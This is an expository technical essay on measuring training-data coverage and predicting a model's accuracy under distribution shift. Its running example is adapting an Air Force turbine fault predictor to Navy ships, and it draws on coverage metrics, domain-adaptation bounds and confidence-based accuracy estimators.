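Compressing data into fewer dimensions can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues used popular visualization methods to project the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but the projections did not preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this objection, since it shows that the few remaining dimensions retain the information the classifier uses.

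The dispute hardly matters to an accrediting authority, because the hull is a poor boundary whichever side is right. It excludes almost every test image in one space and includes almost every one in the other, so neither space's hull separates the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better.

The hull does help to describe one kind of gap, a dimension along which the training data never varied. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls prediction along such a dimension *hyperpolation*. If every Air Force reading had zero salt in the intake air, a reading with any salt lies outside the flat space the data occupy, however far one extends it. A model can extend a temperature trend beyond 45 °C, perhaps badly, but the data contain no salt trend for it to extend.

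### Distance and density

Chemists who use models to predict a molecule's properties from its structure have a lot of practice with boundaries based on closeness. They call the region in which such a model is reliable its applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library that offers 11 ways to estimate this domain, including the bounding box, the convex hull, the distance to the nearest training molecules, and leverage, which measures how far a molecule lies from the centre of the data after allowing for their spread.

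Density is a refinement of distance. The usual method places a small hill $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training examples and adds up their heights at the new point:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x-x_i).$$

Data from a turbine at half power would fall in a low-density region between the idle and cruise clusters, so this method finds the hole that the hull misses. According to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a related density measure correlates with the errors of models that predict forces between atoms. It also agrees well with how much predictions differ among models trained on different samples of the data.

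Someone still has to decide how far from the dataset a new use can be. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes a search for new scents in which a model picked out 18,992 invented molecules with a predicted probability above 0.99. At the threshold derived from the training data, 0.2465, 93.0 per cent of them were inside the applicability domain. The share fell to 68.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.35 and 55.7 per cent at 0.40. The model was equally confident about molecules inside and outside the domain at each threshold, so its confidence could not replace the check. The filter also tended to keep the least novel molecules, although the purpose of the search was to find novel ones. The Navy would face the same trade-off, since a strict limit on distance would restrict approval mainly to turbines that behave like aircraft engines.

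Setting the threshold from the model's errors is less arbitrary. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) related density to two kinds of failure, wrong predictions and wrong error bars, and chose the density threshold that best separated acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. This method needs labelled examples on which the model does badly. The Navy has no labelled ship failures, so it would have to set the threshold from unusual aircraft and hope that the same threshold works for ships.

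Distance also needs a scale. Nobody can say whether a difference of 10 °C is larger than one of 1,000 metres without deciding what matters to an engine, and for images, distance between pixel values is nearly meaningless. Engineers therefore often measure distance between the features a trained network computes. *Coverage*, a page in the documentation of the dataset-checking library DataEval, defines an image as uncovered if the dataset has too few images similar to it. In its example, a dataset has plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, a gap that a typical metadata check would miss. By default, DataEval requires 20 neighbours and treats 1 per cent of the images as uncovered. With that setting, even an excellent dataset has uncovered images, so the result can rank images for inspection but can't serve as a pass mark.

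Features computed by a network have the same blind spots as the network, including a tendency to ignore whatever its training task did not require. Distances based on known structure avoid this problem. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) describes a chemical distance that researchers can compute before training any model, which is the stage the Navy is at. In five of seven tasks, keeping only the molecules most similar to the training set reduced error more with this distance than with any other chemical fingerprint compared. The researchers still rate it as only modestly useful for estimating an applicability domain.

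Measuring how close new data is to the training data can also correct assumptions based on category names. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that left out every material with a given chemical element, with any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or with a given type of crystal structure. They then tested the models on the omitted materials. Many of these tests turned out to be interpolation, because other materials in the training data already covered the same region. Similarly, although "ship" and "aircraft" are different categories, some shipboard readings may fall well within the range of the Air Force's data.

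### Combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage lists what a dataset is missing, which is easier for an engineer to act on than a distance of 4.1 units between ships and aircraft. The method comes from software testing, where most faults involve an interaction of only two, three or four components, according to research cited in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023). Accidents can also arise from combinations. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car's camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, although white trucks and bright skies are each common.

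To compute the coverage of a dataset $D$, an analyst lists the conditions that matter and gives each a finite set of values, cutting continuous ones such as temperature into bins. The analyst then chooses a strength $t$, the number of conditions to combine, and enumerates every valid combination of $t$ values. Call that set $U_t$, and call the combinations that appear in the data $D_t$. Coverage is the share present:

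$$CC_t(D)=\frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}.$$

Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate this with a dataset of four animals.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

With $t=2$ there are three pairs of columns. Each column has two values, so each pair allows four combinations, for 12 in all.

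| Pair of columns | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hair and live birth | 3 | Hair without live birth |
| Hair and habitat | 4 | None |
| Live birth and habitat | 3 | No live birth, in the ocean |

Ten of the 12 possible pairs of values are present, so coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. Each value appears at least once, so checking one column at a time would have found nothing missing. Raising the strength to $t=3$ lowers coverage to 4/8, because four animals can fill at most four of the eight possible rows. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the strength and bins used to compute it are also given.

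An animal that fits the second gap is easy to find, since most fish would do. But a gap matters only if the new mission will meet it. Set difference combinatorial coverage compares the old data with the new mission's data and ignores everything else. If $A$ is the old dataset and $B$ the new one, it is the share of $B$'s combinations that $A$ lacks:

$$SDCC_t(B\setminus A)=\frac{|B_t\setminus A_t|}{|B_t|}.$$

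Suppose the new mission involves an echidna, which has hair, lays eggs and lives in the woods, and a whale, which has no hair, bears live young and lives in the ocean. Each animal contributes three pairs of attribute values and none overlap, so $B_2$ has six members. Five are in the original table and one, hair without live birth, is missing, so the set difference is 1/6. In the other direction, five of the original ten pairs are absent from the new data, so the set difference is 5/10. The measure is asymmetric because a model's training data can cover more or less than a mission needs.

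Coverage can also fail to reveal errors. The whale's row is identical to the orca's, so all its pairs are covered, but a classifier trained on the four animals would call it an orca.

### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set difference and tried it on satellite images, where the task was to decide whether a small image contained an aircraft. Accuracy fell when a model trained on images from Southern California was used on images from Northern California, but not the other way round, even though the southern set was about twice as large.

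The dataset recorded little about each image except its location, so the researchers computed the mean and variance of each image's red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance, which gave twelve properties. They divided each property into three bins and paired each bin with each label, "plane" or "no plane". That makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | Southern set | Northern set |
|---|---|---|
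| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, of 72 | 60 (0.83) | 67 (0.93) |
| Pairs that the other set lacks | 1 of 60 (0.02) | 8 of 67 (0.12) |

Cody and colleagues list the eight pairs that the southern data lacked. All eight involve planes, four in dark images and four in images with strong variation in colour or brightness. The southern images included nothing quite like a plane in a dark scene, and adding ten thousand more southern images might not have helped.

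The same researchers also tried a distance. As a limit they took the typical distance between random portions of the southern set, which is a sensible way to find out how much variation the training data already contain. On their scale the average was −11.8 between southern portions and −12.1 from south to north, a difference much smaller than the spread of either. An average over thousands of ordinary images can easily hide a few dozen strange ones, though they also report that misclassified images were more distant than correctly classified ones. (Distances have a separate use in theoretical bounds on a model's error.)

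This result comes from one dataset and one pair of regions, and random guessing would have picked the harder direction half the time. A set difference of 0.12 also doesn't show how large the loss in accuracy will be. *ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) measured that loss as a fall from 98 per cent accuracy on southern images to 92.19 per cent on northern ones.

They then moved northern images containing a missing combination into the training set, retrained the model, and tested it on the remaining northern images. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen northern images. At higher strengths, more combinations were missing, so they moved more images. Each figure below is the average of three models.

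| Northern images added | Chosen by set difference | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

The model did better with 395 chosen images than with 879 random ones. For the Navy, this suggests that a few hundred well-chosen ship readings might be more useful than a large random sample.

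The comparison has a flaw, which Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. Moving the unusual images into training also removed them from the test, so the models trained on chosen images had an easier test. In the last row of the table, the random group's test still contained roughly 800 unusual images. If that group's models misclassified about 14 per cent of those and otherwise did as well as the models trained on chosen images, the easier test would account for the entire advantage. That error rate is quite plausible for difficult images. At 395 images, the random group's models would have had to misclassify nearly half of the unusual ones, so the easier test is less likely to explain that result. Ahamed and colleagues rightly propose keeping some of the unusual images for testing.

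### Covered and uncovered digits

A better test of coverage is to give one model both covered and uncovered examples. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of several rotations. They described each image by four properties: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it occupies in an autoencoder's compressed space. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of property values was absent from the upright digits.

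| Rotation | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the method does find difficult cases. But at 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images counted as covered, and the model got about four fifths of those wrong, so a covered combination was no evidence that the model would be right.

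The set differences gave similarly mixed results. As the angle increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, while the share of the rotated digits' pairs that the upright digits lacked stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The reverse measure, the share of the upright pairs that the rotated digits lacked, rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but it is difficult to justify as a warning because a model should not perform worse for having learned things the mission never uses. The rise may simply reflect the rotated digits bunching together in a few regions.

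Cody and Freeman later used the reverse direction on six small public datasets, because it had correlated better with error. Its usefulness varied widely between datasets. They also recomputed the conditions in a space, learned by a separate algorithm, where examples of different classes were further apart. The measure then predicted errors better in 10 of 18 comparisons and worse in 3. That is encouraging but inconclusive, and an authority shouldn't assume that a given set difference means the same thing for engines as for aircraft images.

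### Finding the conditions that matter

In the digit experiment, coverage had no correlation with error until the researchers added the autoencoder region. Rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or ink, so the other conditions couldn't capture the rotation that was causing the errors. Any list of conditions can fail this way if it omits one that matters. People who had only worked with aircraft would leave salt off their list, and the Navy's set difference might then be zero even if the dataset didn't cover salt.

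Experiments can at least show which of the listed conditions affect a model's performance. Lanus and Freeman describe a method they call systematic inclusion and exclusion. Researchers build one test set that contains every combination of conditions. They build a training set that leaves out a single combination, train a model from scratch, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the training set size and all other settings the same, and look for differences that chance is unlikely to explain.

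*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) applied this to RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. It measured precision (the share of reported aircraft that are real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model finds). The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

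| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Camera's maximum angle from vertical | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, season affected only recall, and the camera's angle affected neither measure. But a standard correction for running ten tests at once would lower the threshold to 0.005. Biome and hour of day easily meet that threshold, while resolution and season don't. A list of conditions for this task should certainly include biome and hour of day.

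The Air Force could run the same experiment by withholding its desert readings, retraining, and measuring how much worse the model does in the desert. The result would give the Navy some idea of how much worse a model does when its training data lacks a whole climate. The Air Force could not run this experiment for salt, because it has no readings from salty conditions to withhold or test on. It would also need to train many models, which takes little compute for a fault predictor but a lot for a large network.

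### Coverage of a declared domain

Aviation engineers first declare the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, then check whether the data cover them. They call this declaration an operational design domain, a term from standards for self-driving cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies it to the machine-learning part of an aircraft system rather than to the whole system. Unlike an operating envelope, an operational design domain is a statement of intent, and the evidence for it may or may not exist.

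Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, define the domain for a camera that finds the runway during landing. It includes six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. It excludes cases where the runway lacks the standard striped markings or is not fully visible, or where the aircraft is in the approach path of more than one runway. Each condition must then be expressed as a property of the images that someone can check. Mist, for example, becomes a range of contrast and brightness. For the engine data, conditions such as "temperate base" or "warship" would likewise have to be expressed as properties of the sensor readings.

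Under EASA's guidance, test data should cover the whole domain, but the guidance doesn't specify how to demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure and try it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They divide three variables into bins: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed, and 60 for the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which makes 192,000 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data from their existing simulations filled only 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36 per cent, with an average of about 300 rows in each.

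Many of the empty combinations don't need filling. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most 533 feet in ten seconds. If a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, then another aircraft in level flight more than 633 feet above or below can't be a threat with ten seconds to go. In general, with $\tau$ seconds left, the altitudes that matter lie within

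$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\;100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{feet}.$$

Stefani and colleagues removed everything beyond this limit. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which are possible but not dangerous.

After the irrelevant combinations were removed, 76,416 remained, of which the data covered 2,001. Coverage fell to 2.62 per cent because most of the covered combinations were among those removed. That percentage alone would suggest that the dataset had become worse, but the number of combinations still to fill had dropped from 185,545 to 74,415. The remaining task was still large but more manageable, and data about harmless encounters no longer counted towards the total.

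The removals also have to be right. An earlier step cut the count from 55,296,000 to 192,000 by leaving out the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level, so the coverage figure doesn't apply to encounters with a climbing aircraft. For engines, physics could justify removing hot air at high altitude, but an analyst who removed "salt in the intake" as impossible for aircraft engines would have to put it back for ship engines.

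Stefani and colleagues point out that a combination counts as covered once it contains a single example, and that one example doesn't show the system behaves correctly there. No coverage measure shows whether performance drops gradually or suddenly beyond the boundary, so finding out requires a separate search.

### Frequency and labels

A single example is a low standard for machine learning. One failing test is enough to reveal a repeatable fault in conventional software, but a model learns from repetition, and one desert reading among a million may leave its parameters almost unchanged. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore developed ways to count how often each combination appears. In their pilot study with one public dataset and several classical algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not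 predict which, and adding data did not always help. So requiring, say, 50 examples of each combination is better than requiring one, but it does not guarantee good performance.

Aviation guidance treats frequency as a separate requirement, called representativeness, which means that the data should follow the distribution expected in use. An obvious check is the chi-squared test, which compares the observed and expected counts in each bin. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found it unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose half of all flights should be at night and the data have 51 per cent. With 1,000 flights the test statistic is 0.4, well below the usual limit of 3.84. With a million flights it is 400, and the dataset fails over a difference too small to matter in practice. Stefani and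 colleagues prefer measures that don't grow with the number of examples, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.0002 in both cases. They suggest a limit of 0.05 for an excellent match, as a rule of thumb.

All such checks need a target distribution. The Navy could take one from its own operating logs, which would record how often turbines run at each power and temperature, even without labelled faults. It would need to choose the bins carefully and compare combinations of variables as well as single ones, because a dataset can contain the expected shares of hot days and high-power running but no high-power running on hot days.

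None of these measures detects a wrong label. Ranges, hulls and densities normally use only the inputs, so they stay the same if someone swaps "failed" and "sound" throughout the engine data. When combinations include the label, wrong labels can increase the measured coverage. The southern Californian images lacked any plane in the darkest bin, and one dark image of an empty field, mislabelled "plane", would have filled that gap in the count. A single mistake affects coverage most in rare combinations, so reviewers should check the labels there by hand before they accept the figure.

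## Predicting performance in a new mission without labelled data from it

A ship's turbine produces readings every second but may run for years without failing, so the Navy will have plenty of unlabelled data long before it has enough recorded failures to test a model. Suppose it has the Air Force's labelled readings, a fault predictor $f$ trained on them, and a year of its own logs in which nobody has marked the hours that preceded a failure. It wants to know $R_Q(f)$, which is the predictor's error rate at sea if every mistake counts as 1.

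### A ceiling on the error

One answer is an inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any model $f$ in a family of yes-or-no classifiers,

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\; R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

As before, $R_P(f)$ is the error rate in the old mission. The divergence $d(P,Q)$ compares how often two models disagree in the air with how often they disagree at sea. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models in the family, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of air error and sea error that a single model in the family could achieve.

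Suppose the Air Force's model errs on 5 per cent of aircraft hours, the divergence is 0.4, and the best single model would err on 1 per cent of hours in each setting. Then the error rate at sea is at most

$$0.05+0.5\times0.4+0.02=0.27.$$

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the best single model. At sea, $f$ can be wrong only where $g$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at sea at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than in the air, and in the air they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So $f$'s error at sea is at most its error in the air, plus $\tfrac12 d$, plus $g$'s errors in both places, which together are $\lambda$.

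Unlabelled data are enough for a rough estimate of the divergence. The Navy trains a classifier to tell aircraft readings from ship readings. If the classifier mislabels a share $e_P$ of the aircraft readings and $e_Q$ of the ship readings, the estimate is $2(1-e_P-e_Q)$. Error rates of 40 per cent on both give 0.4, and perfect separation gives 2.

Air pressure alone would separate most cruising aircraft from ships, so the Navy's estimate would probably be close to 2 and the ceiling close to or above 100 per cent. The Navy could drop pressure from the inputs or convert all the readings to a standard day. But an input that distinguishes the missions may also help to predict failures, and dropping it could then raise $\lambda$.

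Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled data, because part of it is an error rate at sea, and measuring that takes labels. If ship readings look exactly like aircraft readings, the divergence is zero. But if 30 per cent of those readings mean "failing" in one setting and "sound" in the other, any single model is wrong about them in one of the two settings, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.30. The Navy's unlabelled logs would look the same if $\lambda$ were zero. As Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough labelled target data to measure this term would not need to adapt a model from another setting.

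They treated $\lambda$ as negligible in their experiment, which predicted whether Amazon reviews were favourable. This was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same in reviews of books and kitchenware. An engineer might make the same assumption about bearing wear, but it would be hard to justify for salt corrosion.

The ceiling is usually far above the true error, partly because the divergence depends on the worst pair of models in the family, which may look nothing like $f$ and $g$. The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a finite sample:

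$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, $v$ measures the complexity of the family, and $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. The review classifiers had $v=1{,}601$. With 5,000 reviews of each kind and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance comes to about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left it out of their calculations. For a linear model with 20 inputs, the Navy would need about 4.3 million readings from each setting to bring it down to 0.05. One turbine logs that many in 50 days, but the theorem requires independent readings, and successive seconds are nothing of the kind.

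Even without the allowance, the distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half, so the formula's ceiling on error was higher than the error rate of a coin toss. But more distant product types did produce higher errors. The Navy could therefore use the divergence to choose between, say, helicopter data and fighter data, but it could not put the ceiling in an accreditation report.

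### Accuracy on the line

A ceiling of 27 per cent allows any error rate from zero to 27 per cent, but real models often behave much more regularly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks. It tested each on held-out data from its training population and on data from a different population, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

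Both axes used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $a$. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point is hard to achieve. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 in the table would mean a perfect fit.

| Training data | New data | $R^2$ |
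|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A fresh collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A fresh collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

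Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings generally moved a model along the line, not off it, which makes prediction possible. Suppose one older fault predictor scored 90 per cent in the air and 80 per cent at sea, and another scored 95 and 88 per cent. The line through those points predicts that a new model scoring 97 per cent in the air will score about 92 per cent at sea.

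Someone had to label ship data to test the two older models. Accuracy on the line can therefore spare the Navy from labelling a new test set for every later model, but it cannot be used to predict the first model's performance.

Miller and colleagues partly explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the shift moves the data in a random direction. When there are many dimensions, a shift in a random direction barely changes the combination of features that any one classifier uses, so all the classifiers lose accuracy according to nearly the same rule. The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models learned. A move to sea would violate that condition if it removed the download schedule, on which all the Air Force's models happened to rely.

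They also found exceptions. Models that scored 95 per cent on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 per cent on slides from a new one. Adding random noise to small photographs reduced the $R^2$ to 0.44, but the $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs. Wildlife models pretrained on other images fell on a different line.

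### When better models do worse

In some cases, performance in the new mission falls as performance in the old one rises, so the model that looks best in the old mission is the worst choice for the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) lists examples that earlier researchers had published without drawing attention to them. Several come from tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the training data contain well-known shortcuts.

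Wrong labels can produce the reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly indicated the answer, then corrupted some of the labels. They trained networks to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colours were less informative. Models that did better on the training population also did better on the new one when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

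A network can fit a mislabelled example only by finding something peculiar to it, such as an irrelevant detail, and irrelevant details tend to change in a new setting. In a simplified version of the experiment, adding data raised accuracy in the old setting but lowered it in the new one, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in over 400 models trained on satellite images, after they made the region partly predict the label and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. A competent maintenance office would produce far less noise than that. The relation was weaker but still positive in models that did not fully memorise their training data. This makes the Air Force's check of failure labels against repair records more valuable to the Navy than it looked, and gives the Navy a reason to ask whether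 the training procedure fits every label exactly.

A line that slopes upwards overall may still hide a group in which it slopes down. Suppose model A beats model B in the air, and the two have these accuracies at sea:

| Hours at sea | Share of hours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm weather | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| Heavy spray | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 85.2% | 82.8% |

Model A wins on the total, and a captain in heavy spray would be much better off with B.

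In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in standard benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models got each new example right. They then searched for examples on which the models that were more accurate on data like their training data tended to be less accurate. The table gives the largest subset in which the correlation between the two accuracies was clearly negative, at about −0.3 or below.

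| New setting | Examples | Subset with the relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Wildlife at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles of picture | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the subset.

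Because a search for awkward examples will naturally find some, Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that had played no part in selecting it. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and subsets of the hardest examples showed almost none. The reversal weakened but persisted when the selecting and checking models had different architectures. These results are good evidence that the groups are real, but it is less certain how common they are. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the pooled pattern is "often" an artefact of mixing, but in the published abstract they write that it "can be".

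Such a group is hard to find in advance. In the X-ray subset, 68 per cent of patients had a certain lung-lining condition, compared with 61 per cent overall, a difference too small for a hospital to recognise the group by. Selecting the examples furthest from the training data did not find these groups either, so a distance-based coverage check could miss them.

Labelling a few examples from each suspect group is an unreliable remedy. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two validation examples from each rare group. Validation scores substantially overestimated performance on the final test and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings, since a model can get two examples right by luck.

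### Why the logs leave the answer open

The Navy might still hope that a cleverer method could extract the error rate from its unlabelled logs. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the model raises an alarm whenever vibration is high, and that 1,000 aircraft hours look like this:

| | High vibration | Low vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 80 | 20 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 |

The model makes 200 errors, an error rate of 20 per cent. At sea, 500 of every 1,000 hours show high vibration, and nobody knows which engines are failing.

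Perhaps high vibration is more common in the new mission, but a given level of vibration indicates the same chance of failure as before. Then 80 out of every 260 high readings still come from failing engines, as do 20 out of every 740 low ones. The model makes about 346 false alarms and misses about 14 failures, an error rate of 36 per cent.

It is also possible that failing and sound engines each vibrate as they did before, but more engines are failing. Half the hours at sea would then have to come from failing engines, and the error rate would still be 20 per cent. Both accounts fit the logs perfectly. So does a third, in which every high reading comes from a healthy propeller shaft and every low reading from a failing engine, so the model is always wrong.

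Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the general result that even with perfect knowledge of the old mission and of the new mission's inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new mission without further assumptions that settle what each input means there. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. If a method gives the right answer under the first account of the vibration, it must give a wrong one under the second, because it receives the same data in both.

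Where the assumptions hold, the analyst can predict performance in the new mission by reweighting the old test examples to match it. If a given reading still implies the same chance of failure, the weight is $Q(x)/P(x)$. High-vibration hours then count 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 times and low-vibration hours 0.50/0.74 = 0.68 times, which reproduces the 36 per cent. If failing and sound engines each still produce the same distribution of readings, the weight is $Q(y)/P(y)$, or 5 for failing engines and 0.56 for sound ones, which reproduces the 20 per cent.

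The first kind of weight also requires that every reading seen at sea can occur in the aircraft data. Otherwise $P(x)$ is zero for some readings, and there are no aircraft examples to weight. The method also works badly when $P(x)$ is small but not zero, because if a single aircraft hour stands for 10,000 ship hours, the estimate depends on one label.

### Confidence in place of labels

Most newer methods use the model's own output. Garg and colleagues propose one called average thresholded confidence:

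1. Choose a confidence score $s$. The simplest is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer. A slightly better one was usually negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, which is greatest when the model puts all its probability on one answer.
2. Run the model on labelled data from the old mission that it did not train on, and measure its error rate.
3. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of those examples scoring below $t$ equals the error rate.
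4. Run the model on unlabelled data from the new mission. The share scoring below $t$ is the estimated error rate there.

In symbols, the analyst chooses $t$ so that

$$\Pr_P[s(f(x))<t]=R_P(f),\qquad\text{then reports}\qquad \hat R_Q(f)=\Pr_Q[s(f(x))<t].$$

Suppose the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 held-out aircraft hours. The threshold is set at 0.81 because 50 predictions have confidence scores below it. If 2,600 of 20,000 ship hours score below 0.81, the estimated error rate at sea is 13 per cent. The predictions below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors.

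Another method trains a second model on the same data from a different random start and uses the share of new cases on which the two models disagree as the estimated error rate. This gives a numerical form to the earlier suggestion that the Navy train twenty models and compare them. A cruder method uses the model's average confidence on the new cases as its estimated accuracy. Garg and colleagues first adjusted the models' confidence to match their accuracy on old data, then measured how many percentage points each estimate was from the true value.

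| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, other times and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by other people | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

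The first three rows are impressive for a method that needs no new labels. In the rows for new subgroups, the model learned each broad category from some of its members and was then tested on others, much as the Navy's model would learn "gas turbine" from aircraft and then be applied to a ship. The estimates there are typically off by 11 to 18 percentage points, so a model with an estimated error rate of 13 per cent could be wrong almost never or almost a third of the time.

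The method assumes that uncertain predictions become more common at the same rate as wrong ones. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple setting where a misleading cue becomes more or less reliable but the informative feature keeps its range. If that range shrinks, the method overestimates accuracy. It would also overestimate accuracy if the model confidently classified engines with salt corrosion as sound, because every one of them would score above the threshold and count as a correct prediction.

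*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models from best to worst on the new data, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and counted a score above 0.7 as effective. No method was effective on all 29 datasets. Thresholded confidence was effective on 19, and a method based on agreement on 20. The agreement method assumes that agreement between models falls on the same line as their accuracy, so the line can be estimated from unlabelled data.

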